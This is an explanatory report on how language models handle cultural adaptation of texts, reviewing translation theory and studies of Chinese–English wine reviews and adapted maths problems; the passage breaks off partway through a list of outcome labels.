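# How language models fail to adapt texts across cultures, and why the failures are hard to fix at the time of use

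## What it means to adapt a text for readers of another culture

Cultural adaptation means rewriting a text, in the same language or a different one, so that readers of another culture understand it and find it natural. Translators, playwrights and advertisers have done this for centuries. People now also use large language models for it. These are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and they write by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text.

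The name of the well-known Chinese dish 蚂蚁上树 literally means "ants climbing a tree". A Chinese diner who knows the dish expects noodles, with specks of minced pork as the ants and strands of vermicelli as the branches. An English-speaking diner who sees only the literal translation may well expect insects. Zhang, He and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural Adaptation of Menus*, use the name to illustrate the literal errors that Google Translate and ChatGPT 3.5 made with Chinese food terms. They recommend "Sauteed Vermicelli with Minced Pork" instead.

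That version suits a menu, particularly if the diner does not eat pork. It would be a poor choice in a memoir where a child refuses the dish because its name mentions ants. The translator might keep the literal name and mention the noodles in the next sentence. Or she might substitute an English dish with an equally alarming name, such as toad in the hole, although this would change the family's meal to sausages in batter.

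Ordinary translation moves a text from one language into another, and a faithful translation can leave every foreign reference in place. Localization, a term from the software and retail trades, means fitting a product to a market, including its currencies, date formats, clothing sizes and legal notices as well as its language. Cultural adaptation adjusts a text to what its readers know and expect, and it may be needed even when the language stays the same. If an editor prepares an American recipe for British readers, converting cups to grams is localization, while deciding what to do with "perfect for your Fourth of July cookout" is cultural adaptation.

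In *Translating Across Cultures*, Singh, Patidar and Vig (2024) asked models to adapt dialogue from the American sitcom *Friends* for readers in India. The United States is the source culture, the one the scriptwriters had in mind, and India is the target culture, the one for which the model is adapting the script. Both versions are in English, so weak translation can't explain a bad result. Singh and colleagues suggest that adaptation between languages is this task plus machine translation. This simplification is useful, but it fits less well when the problem is in the wording itself, as it is with the ants.

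### Culture-specific items and Hall's iceberg

"Ants climbing a tree" is a culture-specific item, a word or phrase whose meaning depends on knowledge that one culture shares and another may lack. In *Specific cultural items and their translation* (1995), the translation scholar Javier Franco Aixelá counted such items among the most troublesome problems in translation. He settled on the name "culture-specific item" a year later.

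In 1988 another translation scholar, Peter Newmark, sorted cultural words into five groups, which Singh and colleagues used to mark up the *Friends* scripts. Ecology covers plants, animals and landscape, such as the Grand Canyon. Material culture covers food (such as a meatball sub), clothes, houses and transport. Social culture covers work and leisure, including Thanksgiving. Institutions, organizations and ideas include FICA, the American payroll tax. Gestures and habits include "cha-ching". These five groups were too few for a sitcom, so Singh and colleagues added slang and figures of speech, offensive content, taboo subjects and humour, which can fail even when the reader understands every noun in a joke.

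Whether an item needs attention depends on how familiar it is to the new readers, not on where it came from. Cricket and pizza came to India from abroad, but readers there do not need them explained. Singh and colleagues point out that sausage is ordinary in both the United States and Britain but foreign in India. They therefore graded items by how foreign they are to Indian readers: level 1 for familiar imports such as pizza, level 2 for things that people recognize but have not absorbed, such as sushi and beer, and level 3 for things largely unknown, such as rodeo or Thanksgiving. The same script would need new grades for Canadian readers, so no single list of culture-specific items works for every readership.

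Human judges agree well on whether an item is culture-specific, but less well on what kind it is. Zhang and colleagues had annotators label 4,275 dish names from Chinese restaurants in Britain, and a little over half contained a culture-specific item. The annotators' agreement on whether a name contained one was 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Agreement fell to 0.63 when five annotators graded a smaller sample of names from plain ("sweet and sour pork") to wholly metaphorical ("Buddha jumps over the wall").

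Newmark's groups sort culture by subject matter, whereas the anthropologist Edward T. Hall sorted it by how visible it is, comparing culture to an iceberg. The visible level, which he called technical, is whatever an expert could simply teach a newcomer, such as what goes into a meatball sub or when Thanksgiving falls.

The semi-visible, or formal, level covers customs and accepted ways of doing things, which people learn by trial and error. *The translation of culturally specific items* (Dickins, 2012) gives the example of a custom in many Arabic-speaking countries, where people greet a friend's new haircut with a set phrase that wishes him comfort, and he replies with a set blessing. English speakers have no standard thing to say about a haircut. A translator can easily render the words of the exchange, but an English reader may still not understand why the men are blessing each other.

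The invisible, or informal, level consists of what people absorb without noticing. *Survey of Cultural Awareness in Language Models* (Pawar, Park and colleagues, 2025) mentions the Japanese practice of *haragei*, "belly talk", in which much of the meaning rests on unspoken understanding. In a Japanese office story, a manager who remarks that a proposal is "a little difficult" has probably turned it down. The remark names nothing specific to Japan, and a foreign reader can understand every word and still miss the refusal. Singh and colleagues kept mainly to Hall's two upper levels, which is a large part of the reason to read scores for "items changed" with some care.

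### Five choices for a single phrase

Once a translator has spotted a culture-specific item, she can keep it, explain it, generalize it, replace it, or omit it. A phrase from Dickins can illustrate all five options. Qays and Layla are the doomed lovers of Arabic literature, and an Arabic writer may use their names ironically for any young couple. A character who sees two teenagers approaching might say, "Here come Qays and Layla."

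| Choice | English version | What happens to the remark |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | "Here come Qays and Layla." | The setting stays Arabic. Readers who do not know the names take them for the teenagers' own. |
| Explain | "Here come Qays and Layla, dying of love like the pair in the poems." | The joke arrives, more slowly. |
| Generalize | "Here come the lovebirds." | The teasing survives. The doom and the poetry go. |
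| Substitute | "Here come Romeo and Juliet." | The joke is instant, but the speaker now alludes to Shakespeare. |
| Omit | "Here they come." | Nothing puzzles the reader, and nothing amuses her either. |

Dickins himself suggests the Romeo and Juliet version, but he allows it only in some circumstances. He classes omission as a way of avoiding the problem.

Franco Aixelá divides this range more finely, into eleven strategies in two families, conservation and substitution, which *Cultural Connotation and Stylistic Preservation* summarizes. *YRC-Bench* (2026), a translation benchmark built on Ancient Chinese texts, still uses this division, contrasting "conserved" with "substituted" versions of the same item. Franco Aixelá's substitution family also includes generalizing and deleting. From here on, this report uses "substitution" only for replacing a culture-specific item with a counterpart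 from the target culture.

Experts disagree about substitution in that narrow sense. *Translation procedures, strategies and methods* (Ordudari, 2007) collects some of their views. Newmark accepted cultural equivalents but warned that "they are not accurate". One authority called replacing a term with one that has a similar function in the target culture "the ideal method of translation", while another found it misleading and wanted translators to avoid it. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2022 analysis of Chinese dish names in English, by Amenador and Wang, in which human translators most often replaced the name with an explanation of its meaning. A model that swaps every foreign dish for a local one is therefore using a method that professional menu translators use less often than explanation.

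### Moving the text or moving the reader

The choice of how to adapt each item is part of an old disagreement about how freely to adapt whole texts. In the seventeenth century, the French translator Nicolas Perrot d'Ablancourt published a version of the Greek satirist Lucian that replaced one piece, a lawsuit in which the letter sigma sues the letter tau before a jury of vowels, with a new dialogue about French spelling. Critics of the period called such translations *belles infidèles*, beautiful and unfaithful. In 1680, the English poet John Dryden used the term "imitation" for work that abandons both the words and the sense of the original when it suits the translator. He thought it the best way for a translator to show off, but also "the greatest wrong which can be done" to a dead author's reputation.

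The German theologian Friedrich Schleiermacher described two alternatives for translators in an 1813 essay, which Venuti (2012) reprints in English in *The Translation Studies Reader*. They can leave the writer in peace and move the reader toward him, or leave the reader in peace and move the writer toward the reader. Schleiermacher wanted translators to choose one and keep to it, because if they mixed the two, the writer and the reader "might miss each other completely".

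Lawrence Venuti, the anthology's editor, gave the two directions the names that most scholars now use. A foreignizing translation brings the reader to the text, and a domesticating one brings the text to the reader. Venuti prefers foreignizing, partly on ethical grounds. Cultural adaptation is mostly domesticating. Dickins adds a culture-neutral category between the two, for wording that belongs equally to both cultures. He admits that the borders are fuzzy, and asks whether curry is an Indian dish or by now a British one as well.

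Schleiermacher's ban on mixing methods is hard to defend as a general rule. D'Ablancourt himself reported translating many passages of Lucian word for word and others freely, and most working translators do the same. The ban is more convincing within a single scene, because a scene that changes Thanksgiving to Diwali but keeps the turkey fits neither culture.

Skopos theory, which the German scholar Hans Vermeer developed (*skopos* is Greek for purpose), offers a way to settle the dispute. It holds that a translation should serve its purpose in the target culture and be faithful to the original only as far as that purpose requires. A translator can then treat the ants differently in the menu and the memoir, and be right in both cases. For medical or legal texts, as Singh and colleagues note, factual accuracy comes first. The theory assumes that somebody has stated the purpose, but people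 who ask a chatbot to "make this suitable for Indian readers" often haven't, so the model has to guess.

### Detect, decide, find, rewrite, check

Cultural adaptation has five steps, illustrated here with a line to be adapted for readers in India. An American character says, "I'm not driving to my mother's for Thanksgiving again. Last year the turkey was still frozen."

The adapter first has to detect what is foreign. Thanksgiving is easy to spot, but the turkey is harder, because a frozen one is a disaster only where the bird is the centrepiece of a feast. Next she decides which of the five choices to apply. If she chooses substitution, she has to find a replacement. Diwali also brings families together and involves plenty of food, but it is a religious festival and has no roast bird. She then rewrites the text, which means changing more than one word. She has to replace the turkey, perhaps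 with sweets left over from the year before, and remove any later mention of a Thursday in November. Finally, she checks the result.

Singh and colleagues offer a workable list of aims for that last step. The adapted text should belong to the target culture, avoid offence and stereotype, read naturally, and keep the meaning and intent of the original. These aims compete, because each additional replacement makes the text more local but also risks changing the original meaning.

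Models do not necessarily work in this order, or in steps at all. Given a one-line request, a model usually just writes the new version. The steps are useful for diagnosis because different failures can produce the same output. If "Thanksgiving" remains in the adapted text, the model may have failed to notice it, chosen to keep it, or found nothing better. A remedy for one of these will do little for the others. Detection has received the least attention. Pawar and colleagues observe that researchers have mostly built datasets for particular contexts and have done less work on models that recognize for themselves when culture matters.

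### What "on the fly" means

A language model consists mainly of its weights, a very large collection of numbers set during training. The weights stay fixed while the model is in use, so they are the same for every user and request. Each request includes a text called the prompt, which contains the instructions, the passage to adapt, and anything else the user or the software adds. As the model processes the prompt, it computes long lists of intermediate numbers, called its internal activations, which depend on that text. It uses them to produce each next word.

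An on-the-fly fix is a correction made while the model is in use, without changing its weights. The simplest is cultural prompting, telling the model in the prompt which country or culture to write for. Others include adding retrieved facts to the prompt, giving the model its own draft to revise, and activation steering. Activation steering adds a vector (a list of numbers) to the model's internal state as it writes, to push the output in a chosen direction.

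Fine-tuning is further training on chosen examples. Unlike adaptation on the fly, it changes the model's weights, however little work it takes. An hour of extra training on a few hundred recipes is fine-tuning, while using a steering vector is adaptation on the fly even if researchers spent weeks preparing it.

Early research on culture in language models relied almost entirely on prompting the models and studying their answers. *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 90 papers from 2020 to 2024 and found none that examined a model's internal states.

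### A country in place of a culture

The same survey found that none of the 90 papers explicitly defined culture. The researchers used measurable proxies instead, most often a geographical region (37 papers), a language (35) or both (17). The regions were often countries. Adilazuarda and colleagues call the usual comparison of one country or language with a "Western" norm "sociologically problematic", since the West contains as many different groups and practices as anywhere else. They also defend it as a practical way to show that models serve some populations badly. That seems fair, because a researcher can recruit Indian annotators and write "India" in a prompt but has no equally easy way to specify a culture.

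Treating a country as a single culture, however, hides many differences within it. Liu, Gurevych and Korhonen, in *Culturally Aware and Adapted NLP* (2025), give the example of tofu pudding, which is typically sweet in southern China and salty in the north. A model that adapts a recipe "for China" will therefore surprise many people whichever version it uses. Similarly, millions of Indian Muslims and Christians do not keep Diwali as their own festival. Culture within a country varies with religion, class, caste, age and city. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that India has many subcultures and say that they concentrated on items a national audience would recognize. A good score on such a test is evidence about that broad audience, but it provides little evidence about any particular group within it. Pawar and colleagues also warn that sparse data on under-represented cultures may flatten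 them into a single identity.

### The claim to test

*Do LLMs Understand Wine Descriptors Across Cultures?* (Zou, Wen and colleagues, 2025), a study of Chinese and English wine reviews, makes a testable claim about culturally opaque descriptors. These are descriptive words or phrases, such as flavour notes, that convey little to a particular group of readers or mislead them. "Raspberry" is one for Chinese drinkers who have seldom tasted the fruit.

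Zou and colleagues write that current models "lack reliable mechanisms for on-the-fly cultural adaptation". They attribute this judgement to "the broader literature" but don't cite a particular work. They add that a solution will likely require both automatic detection of culturally opaque descriptors and culture-aware fine-tuning, and they leave the design of both to others. A prompting or steering method that worked reliably across cultures and kinds of text would be evidence against their judgement of current models. Their forecast about the solution would be wrong if either detection or fine-tuning turned out to be enough on its own.

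## A test case: wine reviews in Chinese and English

Most of a wine review consists of comparisons. The critic describes a smell by naming something else that smells like it, which works only for readers who know the other thing. Wine also suits research because critics in different countries review the same bottles independently, and Zou and colleagues built their study on these parallel reviews. If one critic writes "blackberry" and another writes "loquat", the difference probably doesn't come from the wine itself.

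### Two critics, one bottle

The team collected about 20,000 Chinese reviews and 150,000 English ones. Most of the Chinese reviews came from Alexandre Ma and Shen Hao, two critics who often publish in both languages, and from a network of 35 Chinese wine experts. The English ones came from a retailer's website and the search engine Wine-Searcher. The researchers kept only red wines with a stated vintage, because non-vintage blends vary from release to release. They also dropped reviews shorter than 30 words in English or 30 characters in Chinese.

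A program then matched the wines by name and vintage, ignoring accents, so that "Château Nénin" was paired with "Chateau Nenin". Producers often sell different wines under similar names, such as Banfi Centine and Banfi Centine Bianco, so the team checked 1,027 partial matches by hand and threw out 189.

This left about 4,500 wines, with 4,776 reviews in Chinese and 16,746 in English by Western critics. For 3,227 of the Chinese reviews, the same author also wrote an English version. The other paired reviews are separate opinions of the same wine, so even a perfect adaptation of the English review would not reproduce the Chinese one.

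### How much the flavour words overlap

To compare vocabularies, Zou and colleagues used Jaccard similarity, which is the number of items two sets share divided by the number of different items in both sets together:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Jaccard similarity is 0 when two sets have nothing in common and 1 when they are identical. The dataset includes several reviews of the 2016 Château Valandraud, a red Bordeaux. One Chinese critic found stone, blackberry, loquat, underbrush, vanilla and dark chocolate. A Western critic found violet, blackberry, raspberry, spice, chalk and stone. The lists contain ten distinct aromas and share two, blackberry and stone, so their Jaccard similarity is 2/10, or 0.2.

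The researchers extracted flavour words by hand from 250 Chinese and 250 Western reviews and mapped them onto 92 standard descriptors. They compared the reviews at three levels of detail, because two critics who name different berries may still agree that the wine smells of berries.

| Level | Western with Western | Western with Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Exact aroma, such as raspberry | 0.14 | 0.08 |
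| Subfamily, such as red berries | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| Family, such as fruit | 0.48 | 0.40 |

The difference between the columns is statistically significant at every level. The left-hand column also shows that Western reviews share few exact aromas even with one another. Two critics who each name four aromas and agree on one score 1/7, or 0.14. For the Valandraud, the four Western reviews overlapped less with one another (0.05) than with the Chinese ones (0.08). Zou and colleagues attribute this to reviewing habits, since some critics mention only the dominant notes and others list everything they can smell.

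The researchers don't report how much Chinese reviews overlap with one another. If that figure were also about 0.08, the low overlap across cultures might only mean that Chinese critics have a more varied vocabulary. They also turned whole English reviews by Chinese and Western critics into numerical vectors and found that the two groups barely mixed. A handful of critics wrote most of the Chinese reviews, so some of that separation may reflect personal style.

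Words that differ between the two cultures' reviews may still be familiar to readers from both. In a more direct test, three annotators read 40 untranslated reviews from each culture and rated how familiar and how inoffensive the language was on a seven-point scale. Reviews scored between 0.4 and 1.4 points higher with readers from the same culture. The number of annotators was small, but every difference was in this direction.

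### Raspberry

One English review in the dataset begins "Aromas of iris, raspberry, camphor and Mediterranean scrub". Zou and colleagues gave the sentence to seven systems to translate into Chinese. GPT-4o, the OpenAI model then behind ChatGPT, translated every item correctly. Llama, from Meta, translated iris as lily and raspberry as strawberry. The French model Mistral changed "100% Merlot" to one percent Merlot. NLLB, a dedicated translation system, omitted the raspberry and translated "scrub" as washing.

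GPT-4o clearly produced the best translation, but it would still puzzle many Chinese readers because raspberries are uncommon in China. Zou and colleagues suggest explaining the fruit or replacing it with one that has a similar flavour, such as blueberry.

That proposal comes from Jin, Lv and colleagues (2022), in *Chinese localisation of wine aroma descriptors*, who set out to adapt a standard teaching kit of 54 bottled wine aromas. They asked 150 young Chinese consumers, none of whom had travelled abroad, which of the 54 aroma names they didn't know. Raspberry was unfamiliar to 93 of them. Next, 22 trained tasters at a Chinese wine school sniffed the unfamiliar aromas and wrote down what everyday thing each one smelled like. Seven wrote "blueberry" for the raspberry vial. Finally, the tasters smelled the vials alongside the real local products and rated how similar they were.

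Blueberry is a weak substitute. It averaged 2.5 on a scale from 1 ("not similar") to 5 ("very similar"), and 74 of the 150 consumers didn't know blueberries either. Jin and colleagues kept substitutes that scored as low as 1.5, so some of their other replacements are stranger. They replaced blackcurrant with cough syrup, hawthorn cake and a herbal loquat paste that people take for coughs. Muscat grapes became papaya or washing powder, and musk became cat fur. The best match was black pepper for thyme, at 3.7. The tasters found no acceptable substitute for clove, violet, saffron or blackcurrant bud. The researchers didn't test the new vocabulary on actual wines.

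In an Australian study, *Understanding Chinese sensory preferences for varied wine styles*, Corsi, Cohen and Lockshin (2014) gave the same wines to two groups drawn from 263 Chinese drinkers. One group described the wines using a list of Western flavour words, and the other used a list of proposed Chinese counterparts. The researchers counted a pair of words as equivalent if drinkers applied both to the same wines. For reds and a fortified tawny, 8 of 14 pairs met this standard. Strawberry matched yangmei (waxberry), a tart red fruit, but raspberry did not match fresh wolfberry (goji berry).

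This test was noisy. Clove was on both lists, but by the same standard it was not equivalent to itself. Mango also failed to match itself among the white and sparkling wines. A failed pair is therefore poor evidence that two flavours differ.

Familiarity with a flavour also changes over time. In a University of South Australia (2015) announcement of the same project, Corsi used blueberry as an example of a flavour that means nothing to someone who has never tasted it. Lishi Zeng, a Chinese-born wine researcher interviewed in SBS's *Aussie wine with 'hints of smoked sausage' bound for Chinese market*, first ate a blueberry as a student in France. Chinese growers have since planted many more blueberries, and output rose from 347,200 tonnes in 2020 to 810,000 in 2025, according to Xinhua's *China's blueberry industry embraces dual growth strategy for high-quality development* (2026). Blueberries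 were once a luxury in China and are now an ordinary supermarket fruit. A substitution that suits Chinese readers today would have confused many of them ten years ago, and language models learn from text written throughout that period.

Replacing one fruit with another may also be the wrong choice for a casual drinker. *Testing lexical equivalences for wine flavours in emerging markets* (Corsi, 2017), the journal version of the Australian work, reports that drinkers picked generic words such as "smooth" and "fruity" about three times as often as specific ones. Generalizing "raspberry" to "red fruit" loses detail, but a casual drinker may not want that detail. The 2014 trial found no significant difference in liking or willingness to buy between the group given Chinese words and the group given Western ones. When choosing a wine for a business dinner, participants tended to prefer Western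 descriptions.

### Earthy

English-speaking critics often use "earthy" as praise, but a literal Chinese version, 土味, suggests something dirty or unrefined. Zou and colleagues recommend 泥土气息, "aroma of soil", instead. According to Politics/Letters' *Tuwei Cyber Culture in China*, people also use 土味 more broadly for anything uncouth, unfashionable or lowbrow, including a genre of rural short videos.

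Chinese readers know what soil smells like, so a translator doesn't need to explain an earthy aroma or replace it with a local equivalent. The translator only needs a more elegant phrase for the same smell. A model that treated every culturally unfamiliar description as if it named a fruit readers didn't know would look for a substitute here and make the review worse.

Wine writers have collected many words that Chinese readers recognize but misunderstand. "Spicy" suggests chilli heat, so Danielle Liu, a translator who works for the Wine and Spirit Education Trust, told The Linguist (2017) that she writes "flavours of cinnamon". Cinnamon may also mislead. In *Sarah Heller MW on the Language of Wine*, the wine expert Sarah Heller reports that the wine live-streamer Xing Wei avoids spices because most Chinese people associate them with meat stews. She adds that a good "finish" in baijiu, the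 Chinese grain spirit, means alcohol that the drinker can feel after swallowing, which is nearly the opposite of its meaning for wine. In Port's *The language of wine*, an Australian critic praised the blackberry in a Cabernet at a dinner in Beijing, and the man opposite thought this meant the wine tasted like his BlackBerry phone.

A word that readers know in a different sense can mislead them more than a word they don't know. Robinson (2021), in *The evolving language of wine*, mentions complaints from Asia that wine courses rely too much on gooseberries, but a reader who has never heard of gooseberries at least knows that she is missing something. Lambert (2023), in *Decolonising the wine lexicon*, explains that the South African gooseberry is orange and sweet, whereas the one in tasting notes is green and tart. A South African reader may therefore picture the wrong wine without noticing.

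A comparison can describe a smell accurately and still convey the wrong judgement of it. Lambert describes a tasting in Hong Kong where Europeans called a smell "green pepper" and disliked it, while local guests compared the same smell to ginseng and liked it.

General tasting terms are no easier to translate. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *A Parallel Corpus-Driven Approach to Bilingual Oenology Term Banks*, aligned 1,211 English reviews with their published Chinese translations and looked for the usual counterpart of each common term. "Palate" became "style" or "taste" depending on the sentence, "nose" became "scent" or "nasal cavity", and "notes" had no acceptable counterpart, because translators usually leave it out. Most of the models in Zou and colleagues' study translated "nose" as the body part. Open Forum's *In vino ineptias* (2026) points out that Chinese reviews express "elegance"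 with words that mean "charming" and "introverted".

### How people rated the models

Zou and colleagues turned these difficulties into three criteria for judging an adapted review. Cultural proximity means the review uses terms familiar to its new readers, so "blueberry" should score higher than "raspberry" in China. Cultural neutrality means it avoids provoking a bad reaction, as 土味 might. Cultural genuineness means it preserves the quality of the original descriptor. Swapping clove for something more familiar would fail this last criterion, since nothing familiar in China smells like clove.

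The evaluation also used four criteria that are more conventional: grammar, faithfulness of information, faithfulness of style, and overall quality. Five people fluent in both languages scored the texts from 1 to 7. Four were master's students, in subjects including computer science and food science, and one was a Master of Wine, a demanding professional qualification. They judged 82 test cases for adaptation into Chinese and 42 for adaptation into English. The models were instructed to adapt each review for the new consumers, so these are results for cultural prompting.

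These are the average scores for translation into Chinese:

| Translator | Overall quality | Faithfulness of information | Proximity | Neutrality | Genuineness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5.9 | 6.2 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 6.1 |
| Qwen2.5 | 5.6 | 5.7 | 6.0 | 5.8 | 5.5 |
| Human | 5.0 | 5.1 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 5.7 |
| ChatGLM4 | 4.7 | 5.5 | 5.6 | 5.3 | 5.5 |
| Llama 3.1 | 4.6 | 4.5 | 5.9 | 5.7 | 4.8 |
| Phi-3.5 | 3.7 | 4.1 | 5.6 | 5.3 | 4.4 |
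| Mistral | 3.1 | 3.8 | 4.8 | 4.7 | 4.6 |

GPT-4o scored almost a full point higher than the human translators on overall quality, but lowest of all on proximity. It also scored highest on genuineness, although the paper's discussion ranks the humans first. The Master of Wine thought both GPT-4o's translations and the human ones were perhaps too literal, "correct but boring".

A model can score high on proximity while translating badly. Phi, a small Microsoft model, scored 5.6 despite getting much of the content wrong. In the sentence about the iris and the raspberry, it replaced the iris with jasmine, which is familiar in China. Llama and Mistral often turned raspberry into blueberry or blackberry, and thyme into bay leaves or cinnamon. Zou and colleagues treat these as adaptations because each replacement belongs to the same aroma subfamily as the original. Some may be, but a weak model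 that has only partly learned the Chinese word for raspberry would produce the same output, and the scores cannot distinguish adaptation from error.

GPT-4o's score of 4.5 is a little odd, because Qwen and ChatGLM, two Chinese models, also translated flavour words fairly literally yet scored 6.0 and 5.6. Stricter raters may have scored GPT-4o's translations, or its wording may really differ in ways the averages don't show.

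The translators' scores were far closer for translations into English. All scored between 6.3 and 6.7 for proximity, with the humans lowest, and GPT-4o again scored highest for overall quality (5.8, against 5.3 for the humans).

### Four prompts and a trade-off

The most informative experiment in the study kept the model fixed and changed the instructions. Zou and colleagues had GPT-4o translate English reviews into Chinese with four different prompts:

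- Direct translation asked only for a translation.
- The cultural prompt asked for a version adapted to a Chinese-speaking consumer.
- The detailed cultural prompt asked for a version that fits Chinese wine culture and avoids terms with negative connotations.
- Self-explanation took two turns. The model first had to find flavour and aroma descriptions that Chinese consumers would find unfamiliar and uncomfortable. It then had to translate the review, replacing those descriptions with more familiar and comfortable ones.

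| Prompt | Faithfulness of information | Genuineness | Proximity | Neutrality | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translation | 6.38 | 6.31 | 4.38 | 5.81 | 5.69 |
| Cultural prompt | 6.24 | 6.12 | 4.50 | 5.74 | 5.94 |
| Detailed cultural prompt | 5.75 | 5.69 | 4.88 | 5.69 | 5.56 |
| Self-explanation | 4.94 | 4.56 | 5.75 | 6.62 | 5.50 |

The reviews became more familiar and less faithful with each step down the table. From direct translation to self-explanation, proximity rose by 1.37 points, faithfulness of information fell by 1.44, and genuineness fell even further. Overall quality hardly changed, so the raters did not think the extra familiarity made the reviews better, or much worse.

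In this evaluation, people evidently rated translations written by GPT-4o, although the paper's caption describes it as "by GPT4o", which could mean that the model rated its own work. The scores appear under the heading "Human Evaluation", and those for the cultural prompt, once rounded, are identical to the human scores for GPT-4o in the main comparison.

The sample was probably small. The table doesn't give its size, but every average for the other three prompts is a multiple of 1/16, to within rounding, which would be an unlikely coincidence unless each average came from 16 ratings. With so few ratings, the 0.12-point difference in proximity between direct translation and the cultural prompt could easily be chance. The changes of well over a point under self-explanation are harder to attribute to chance, especially because the detailed prompt falls in between on proximity, faithfulness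 and genuineness.

The simple cultural prompt, which told GPT-4o that the reader was Chinese, left the model's choice of flavours almost unchanged. This failure matters most for on-the-fly adaptation. Zou and colleagues suggest that most of the sensory words in a review are culturally neutral and need no adapting. That may be part of the reason, but the self-explanation prompt led GPT-4o to make many changes to the same kind of text. GPT-4o evidently could produce more familiar wording, but did so only when the prompt spelled out the steps of detecting and replacing unfamiliar terms.

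Faithfulness suffered so much partly because of how the criteria work. A rater who checks whether the Chinese text "accurately reflects the original input" will mark it down for replacing raspberry with blueberry, however sensible the substitution. Genuineness scores should suffer less, since a close match would preserve the quality of the flavour. Their fall to 4.56 suggests that many of the replacements were not close. Some of this may be impossible for any model to fix. Even the 22 tasters in Ningxia, who smelled the real aromas, found no match for raspberry that scored above 2.5 out of 5.

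The trade-off between proximity and faithfulness is not fixed, however. With the ordinary cultural prompt, Qwen scored 6.0 for proximity and 5.7 for faithfulness, higher on both than GPT-4o with self-explanation. The comparison is rough because the sample sizes differ, but it suggests that another model can make a review more familiar to its readers with less loss of faithfulness.

None of the four prompts asked the model to keep "raspberry" and add a few words about its taste, although Zou and colleagues mention explanation as an option. An explanation would make the review longer but leave its content intact, and it might have avoided much of the conflict. The results also don't show which descriptors GPT-4o flagged in the first turn of self-explanation, so it is unclear whether the model failed to detect the right words or detected them and failed to find good counterparts. The experiment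 didn't test more elaborate prompting methods or retrieved facts.

The raters could read the English original, so they could see everything that a substitution had lost. A customer in Chengdu who sees only the Chinese text might well have preferred the self-explained version, at least until she tasted the wine and found that it didn't match the description.

### Automatic scores and a model as judge

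Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, so translation researchers usually rely on automatic metrics that compare a model's output with a human-written reference text. The best known, BLEU, counts the short sequences of words that the two texts share. Zou and colleagues used Kendall correlation to measure how well BLEU and three other metrics agreed with their human raters. The correlation is 1 when two measures rank texts in the same order, 0 when the rankings are unrelated, and −1 when they are opposite.

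For translation into Chinese, the four metrics correlated with faithfulness of information at 0.28 to 0.41, with genuineness at 0.31 to 0.39, with proximity at 0.14 to 0.26, and with neutrality at 0.13 to 0.24. The correlations with genuineness were somewhat higher than those with proximity and neutrality, as expected, because genuineness rewards staying close to the original. For translation into English, the correlations with proximity and neutrality were slightly negative and indistinguishable from zero.

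A developer who chose a system by these metrics would favor less familiar language. GPT-4o led on three of the four metrics for translation into Chinese but had the lowest human score for proximity. In the prompt experiment, BLEU fell from 16.5 for direct translation to 13.7 for self-explanation, while proximity rose. Metrics of this kind penalize a translation for using "blueberry" where the reference has "raspberry".

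When GPT-4o judged the Chinese texts on the same seven criteria as the human raters, it scored them higher on every one. It rated their overall quality 5.71, compared with 4.13 from the human raters, and their neutrality 6.43, compared with 5.0. A developer relying on its scores would have missed many of the phrases that bothered readers.

In the English direction, GPT-4o gave lower scores than people did for proximity, genuineness and style, and higher scores for the rest. The largest gap was in proximity, where GPT-4o gave 5.23 and people gave an average of 6.86. That human average can't be quite right, because it is higher than any single translator's score in the main comparison. Zou and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o's judgements and the human ones are not strongly correlated.

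### What the study left out, and newer models

Zou and colleagues did not test the remedies they recommend. They did not build a detector for culturally opaque descriptors or fine-tune a model. Self-explanation is the closest they came to automatic detection, since the model must pick out the difficult words before it translates, but nobody checked its list against the judgement of Chinese readers. Their own evidence on whether models can adapt at the time of use comes from one pair of languages and four prompts, three of which they tried only on GPT-4o.

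The language models are also old, all dating from 2024. One was the November version of GPT-4o, and the other five were small, most with seven to nine billion weights. Newer models might know more about what Chinese drinkers eat, or choose closer substitutes.

*SommBench* (Brach, Bedej and colleagues, 2026) offers some indirect evidence. The researchers worked with a professional sommelier to test 18 language models on wine, including GPT-4o and several models from 2025. GPT-4o answered 90% of the multiple-choice questions on wine theory correctly, and GPT-5 97%. When the models had to fill in missing facts about a wine, such as its region or acidity, the best model scored only about 65%, and GPT-5 (57%) did worse than GPT-4o (63%).

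The hardest task was to decide whether a wine suited a dish. Brach and colleagues scored it with the Matthews correlation coefficient, on which 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect agreement with the sommelier. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest, at 0.39, while GPT-4o scored 0.19 and GPT-5 scored 0.17. Many models approved too many pairings. For example, GPT-4o-mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, accepted 82% of the pairings that the sommelier had rejected.

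Knowledge of wine theory improved between GPT-4o and GPT-5, but judgement about flavour did not. A single sommelier supplied all the benchmark's answers, and experts often disagree about pairings, so some of the apparent errors may be differences of taste. The benchmark covers eight European languages but not Chinese. It also includes no tasks that involve writing or adapting tasting notes, so its results don't show whether GPT-5 would replace the raspberry, explain it, or keep it.

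## Swapping names, foods and festivals

A school maths problem contains more kinds of culture-specific item than a wine review. A few sentences about a bake sale can include names, a currency, a cake, a shop and a public holiday, and a model adapting the problem has to deal with all of them. *Who Brought Easter Eggs to Eid?* (Suchdev and Lovato, 2026) traced how three leading models of mid-2025 (Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro) handled such items. All three replaced nearly every name and currency, but they often chose different replacements from one another, and each used a narrower range of names than the English originals did.

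### Sixty problems in seven languages

The problems come from GSM8K, a collection of about 8,500 grade-school word problems in English. Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Cultural Translation*, had already marked cultural items in GSM8K problems and sorted them into 52 categories. Suchdev and Lovato picked 60 problems that cover all 52. Each model adapted each problem once for seven groups of pupils: speakers of Bengali, Punjabi and Hindi in India, of Sindhi and Urdu in Pakistan, and of Sicilian and Italian in Italy. This produced 1,260 adapted problems.

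The prompt gave the model the role of an elementary school maths teacher in the target country, teaching in the target language. It asked for a translation that would fit the pupils' cultural context but didn't specify which items to change or keep. This is a simple form of cultural prompting, and probably close to what a busy teacher would type.

The researchers identified 309 items in the English problems that a model might adapt. Across seven languages and three models, that gave them 6,489 outcomes to classify, including many where nothing changed. They used five labels:

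- *Preserved* means that the item stayed the same apart from translation.
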